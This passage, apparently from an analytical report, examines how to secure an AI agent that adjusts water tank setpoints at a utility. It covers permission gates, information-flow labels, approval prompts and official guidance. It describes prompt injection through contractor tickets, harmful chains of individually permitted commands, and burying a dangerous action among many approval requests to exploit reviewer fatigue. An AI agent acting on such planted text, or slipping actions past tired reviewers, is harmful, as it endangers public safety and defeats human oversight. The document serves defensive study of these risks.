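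$$\max_{a \in P} H(a, s).$$

The utility chooses $P$ in advance. The attacker chooses $a$, and he can also wait for a day when $s$ suits him.

### The worst permitted setpoint

Suppose the gate at the water utility accepts setpoints for station B between 2.0 and 4.5 metres. It blocks a command for 6.0 metres, which would make the tank overflow. It allows a command for 2.0 metres, which is a sensible level on most days. But today the town needs 3.5 metres of water in the tank as a fire reserve. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, so at 2.0 metres it would hold 200 cubic metres of water instead of the 350 needed.

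After the command, the controls don't refill the tank. If the water starts at 4.0 metres and the town uses 30 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by 30 centimetres an hour and drops below the fire reserve after an hour and 40 minutes.

A rate limit gives people time to notice a harmful change. If the setpoint can fall by at most 10 centimetres in any hour, it stays at or above 3.5 metres for five hours. The limit must apply to the total change, or the agent could make the same reduction through many small calls. It doesn't help if nobody looks at the tank during those five hours, and it also delays legitimate changes.

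A state-dependent rule would refuse the command. The gate could set the minimum to 2.0 metres or the day's fire reserve, whichever is higher. Today's reserve is 3.5 metres, so the gate would accept only settings from 3.5 to 4.5 metres. This works only if neither the contractor nor the agent can alter the reserve figure, since false telemetry would defeat the rule. The rule also covers only the hazard written into it. If a crew is working at an open hatch 4.2 metres up the tank wall, a setting of 4.5 metres is dangerous, but the gate would still allow it.

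A physical interlock, such as a float switch that stops the supply pump at 4.7 metres, prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands. To protect the fire reserve, the utility could put the customers' outlet 3.5 metres above the tank floor, so that only the fire main could draw water from below that height. This limit would hold even if an attacker controlled every computer at the utility, but it would also keep that water from customers on days when the town needs a smaller reserve.

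### Work that depends on untrusted text

During an incident, an engineer often learns the next step from an error message, a supplier's bulletin or a ticket. CaMeL and similar designs set the plan before the agent reads any of these, so they don't suit incident response.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured the cost with 60 tasks involving shopping, code repositories and daily life. In every task, the agent had to change its plan in response to something it read, and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. The results for GPT-4o were:

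| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55% | 28% |
| ProtectAI (a classifier) | 0% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent (updates tool permissions during the task) | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT (plans ahead, but can approve changes to the plan) | 30% | 1% |

CaMeL also completed none of these tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so CaMeL's results on the benchmark are a poor guide to how well it would handle incident response.

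DRIFT, which some of the same researchers developed, offers the best compromise among the defences that stopped nearly all attacks. A determined attacker could succeed more often than the test showed, because the test used one standard form of attack. The researchers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which is the usual fallback. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that current systems ask the user to endorse an action when it has to depend on untrusted text. Nobody has a principled way to determine which tasks that require such actions can be made secure, and the paper calls this the deepest open problem in the area.

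For now, the utility could let its agent read everything during an incident but take only a few prepared actions, such as starting a standby pump. The utility would choose actions whose worst outcome it could tolerate and leave the rest to the engineer.

### Harmful combinations

Suppose the town's fire plan requires 500 cubic metres of water across stations A and B, which have identical tanks. The tanks hold 600 cubic metres when one is filled to 4.0 metres and the other to 2.0, but only 400 when both are at 2.0. An attacker could get the agent to lower both to 2.0 metres, and each command would pass a check that covered only one station.

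*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, says that one of the risks remaining with CaMeL comes from combining data flows that are each permitted individually. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies, similarly warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated.

The best remedy is to check the combined result as well as each call. If the tanks at two stations must together hold at least 500 cubic metres, a rule on their total covers every order in which an agent could lower them. But the gate must calculate that total from the setpoints, because the gauges would still show the original 800 cubic metres if a second command arrived straight after the first. It must also include commands from other agents and from earlier sessions. Somebody still has to realize that the two stations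 depend on each other before they can write the rule.

### Rules that are wrong, outdated or too broad

A range of 2.0 to 4.5 metres that was right when an engineer wrote it may be wrong a year later, after a new housing estate has raised the fire reserve. The Australian guidance warns about outdated lists of permitted actions. It also describes systems that check an agent's permissions once at startup and keep relying on the result after circumstances change.

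People also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows one lets the agent do almost anything.

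To limit these errors, the utility could give every rule an owner and an expiry date, and have the gate check permissions at each call. Software can also catch some rules that are too broad. In auto mode, where a classifier instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, the system ignores any rule that would let arbitrary code bypass the classifier. But software can't detect that the fire reserve has changed unless somebody records the change.

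### Labels that spread

Labels protect a system only if they follow untrusted data to everything it influences. In *SPA* (2026), an action inherits the restrictions on any data that determines whether it runs. If a program closes a valve when a ticket reports a leak, the command carries the ticket's label, even though the utility chose the valve. As agents share notes and results, more of their work becomes restricted in this way.

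Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with teams of five to 20 agents. In most experiments, each task had 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced a label, and any agent that handled labelled data kept the label from then on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a label or ran under one.

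Direct connections between agents slowed the spread of labels because messages didn't pass through intermediaries. With four labelled calls, sending everything through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points over direct links. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but five fully connected agents have 10 links to monitor, and 20 agents have 190. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread further, but no arrangement stopped it. The simulation used no language model and tracked confidential data, but labels for untrusted data can spread the same way.

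*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the two-model design slows this process by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another method, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone, so that the new response carries fewer labels.

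Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. At the utility, the engineer might confirm a tank level given in a ticket, and the gate would then treat the number as trusted. An attacker who got that confirmation by deception would also get past the labels.

### What the approver sees

A request to approve `set_level(station="B", metres=2.0)` shows the engineer a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. The system approved actions automatically in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a short command looked routine but ran a script that could contain any code.

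A better prompt would show that the tank will drop below today's fire reserve in an hour and 40 minutes, and that the number came from a contractor. It could also show that restoring the reserve from 2.0 metres would take seven and a half hours at a net inflow of 20 cubic metres an hour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether people can undo an action.

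Even a clear prompt can come with a false reason. The contractor might write that a crack in the tank makes any level above 2.0 metres dangerous, and the agent might repeat this in its summary. An engineer who sees only the ticket and the summary can't judge whether the claim is true any better than the agent can. He needs independent evidence, such as a photograph from his own staff.

The order in which the reviewer receives information also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people tend to accept even a system's wrong suggestions, and agree more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this with harmless-looking summaries, and to wear reviewers down with repeated requests.

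### How well people catch dangerous actions

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

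These results come from a company promoting its own automated alternative. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. An engineer responsible for a real tank might be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous and came without a persuasive cover story. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless.

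Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in this test. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053). The classifier also missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense if the reviewer knows the system and has time to investigate, but the study gives no reason to rely on quick approvals.

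Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent as it attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

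The 67% figure may partly reflect who received the prompts, because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action no longer saw prompts about it. Still, the participants' own rules did not make them safer overall. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every system, so an operator's confidence in an approval process is weak evidence that it works.

More requests for approval can also make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer whose chance of judging a request properly after $\ell$ earlier reviews is

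$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can handle before getting tired. With $C = 50$, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of dangerous actions through, while sending 72% of actions let through 22%.

An attacker can exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Suppose $C = 25$ and the system asks about 88% of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has answered 44 requests, so $r = 1 - 0.02 \times 19 = 0.62$. The harmful action then has about a 38% chance of approval. These figures follow from the fatigue Turan assumed and were not measured in people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as sessions went on, but unlike Turan's reviewer, who starts with a perfect record, they were unreliable from the start.

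The utility should therefore keep approvals rare and make each one worth reading. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to keep them attentive. For station B, the engineer could inspect the gauge and estimate a suitable level before seeing the agent's number.

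### When refusing is dangerous

A gate that refuses doubtful commands works well for office software, where refusal usually leaves things as they were. At a water utility, the tank can keep draining after a refusal because the town goes on using water. Suppose the supply pump has stopped and the tank is at 2.0 metres. If the gate blocks the agent's command to start the standby pump because a ticket influenced that command, the tank will be empty in six hours and 40 minutes.

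An attacker could also cause harm by planting text suspicious enough to make a security check stop the agent just when the utility depends on it. A design that blocks every harmful command could still leave the town's pump off if nothing else can start it.

The Australian guidance advises agents to stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. Industrial equipment then needs a safe way to keep running without the agent. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies, calls for a return to conventional automation or manual control. It says that AI systems should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations" and that operators should plan how to bypass or replace them.

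At station B, an ordinary controller could keep the tank at a fixed default level whenever the agent was unavailable. The utility could also make each of the agent's setpoints expire after a few hours, so a bad value wouldn't stay in force for long after the agent stopped. It would have to choose the default level carefully, because a nearly full tank is sensible for fire protection but not if the wall really is cracked.

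Manual control also requires staff who remember how to run the station themselves. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators poorly prepared to intervene when they are most needed. The utility would need to practise running the station without its agent.

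### What the authorities advise

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, published the principles in December 2025. The principles use the Purdue model, which divides industrial systems into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place predictive machine-learning models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where language models may work on data exported from the industrial network. The principles do not ban language models from the lower levels.

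The agencies' advice on physical safety is much firmer. They say AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it is unreliable and can fabricate information. They also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and to use safety thresholds and alternative sensors where AI changes control logic.

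CISA and its partners prefer systems that push data out of the industrial network, so the AI has no permanent connection back into it. They also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. The utility's shared service account wouldn't meet this recommendation if other software or staff used it too.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organizations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The guidance includes an example of a confused deputy, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then exploits the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent made the changes.

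Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when the agent needs approval. It recommends approval for actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. Until security practices mature, organizations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

This leaves room for agents to gain privileges later, since the guidance also describes introducing them in stages. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to explore AI for cyber defence, starting with lower-risk uses. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the directorate (2026) again advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

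The utility's agent goes well beyond this advice, since it reads contractors' tickets and changes tank levels. To follow both documents, the utility could run the agent on its business network with exported copies of the logs and tickets. The agent would draft recommendations, and the engineer would make changes through a separate system that the agent had no credentials for.

### The cost of withholding privileges

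Withholding the setpoint tool slows the utility and gives the engineer more work. If the agent would make 200 setpoint changes a year, each saving 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, the privilege would be worth $4,000 a year. If losing the fire reserve when it is needed would cost $2 million, the privilege is worth granting only if the chance of that happening through the agent is below 0.2% a year.

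By an earlier calculation, a contractor who files ten dishonest tickets a month has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. If every success led to the full loss, the privilege would save money on average only if the utility expected such a contractor less than once in about 225 years. In practice, many successes would do less damage, and a state-dependent minimum would reduce the loss much further. But the calculation shows why a modest saving doesn't justify giving the agent control of something so valuable.

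The benefits can be larger elsewhere. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than other users, though those users may have been more productive anyway. A 20-minute delay matters little for a tank whose level falls 10 centimetres in that time, but it could matter a great deal when an intruder is moving through a computer network.

Some tasks that need a fast response don't need a language model. CISA advises operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. A simple controller can start a standby pump within seconds, and the text of a ticket can't change what it does. Tasks that require judging a contractor's report can usually wait for an engineer.

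Privilege separation is harder to apply in cyber defence because an agent often has to interpret untrusted text and act quickly. A utility might let an agent disconnect an office laptop immediately, since the worst result is a few hours of lost work. Giving it the same power over the computer that runs the pumps would let an attacker shut down the water supply by making that computer look infected.
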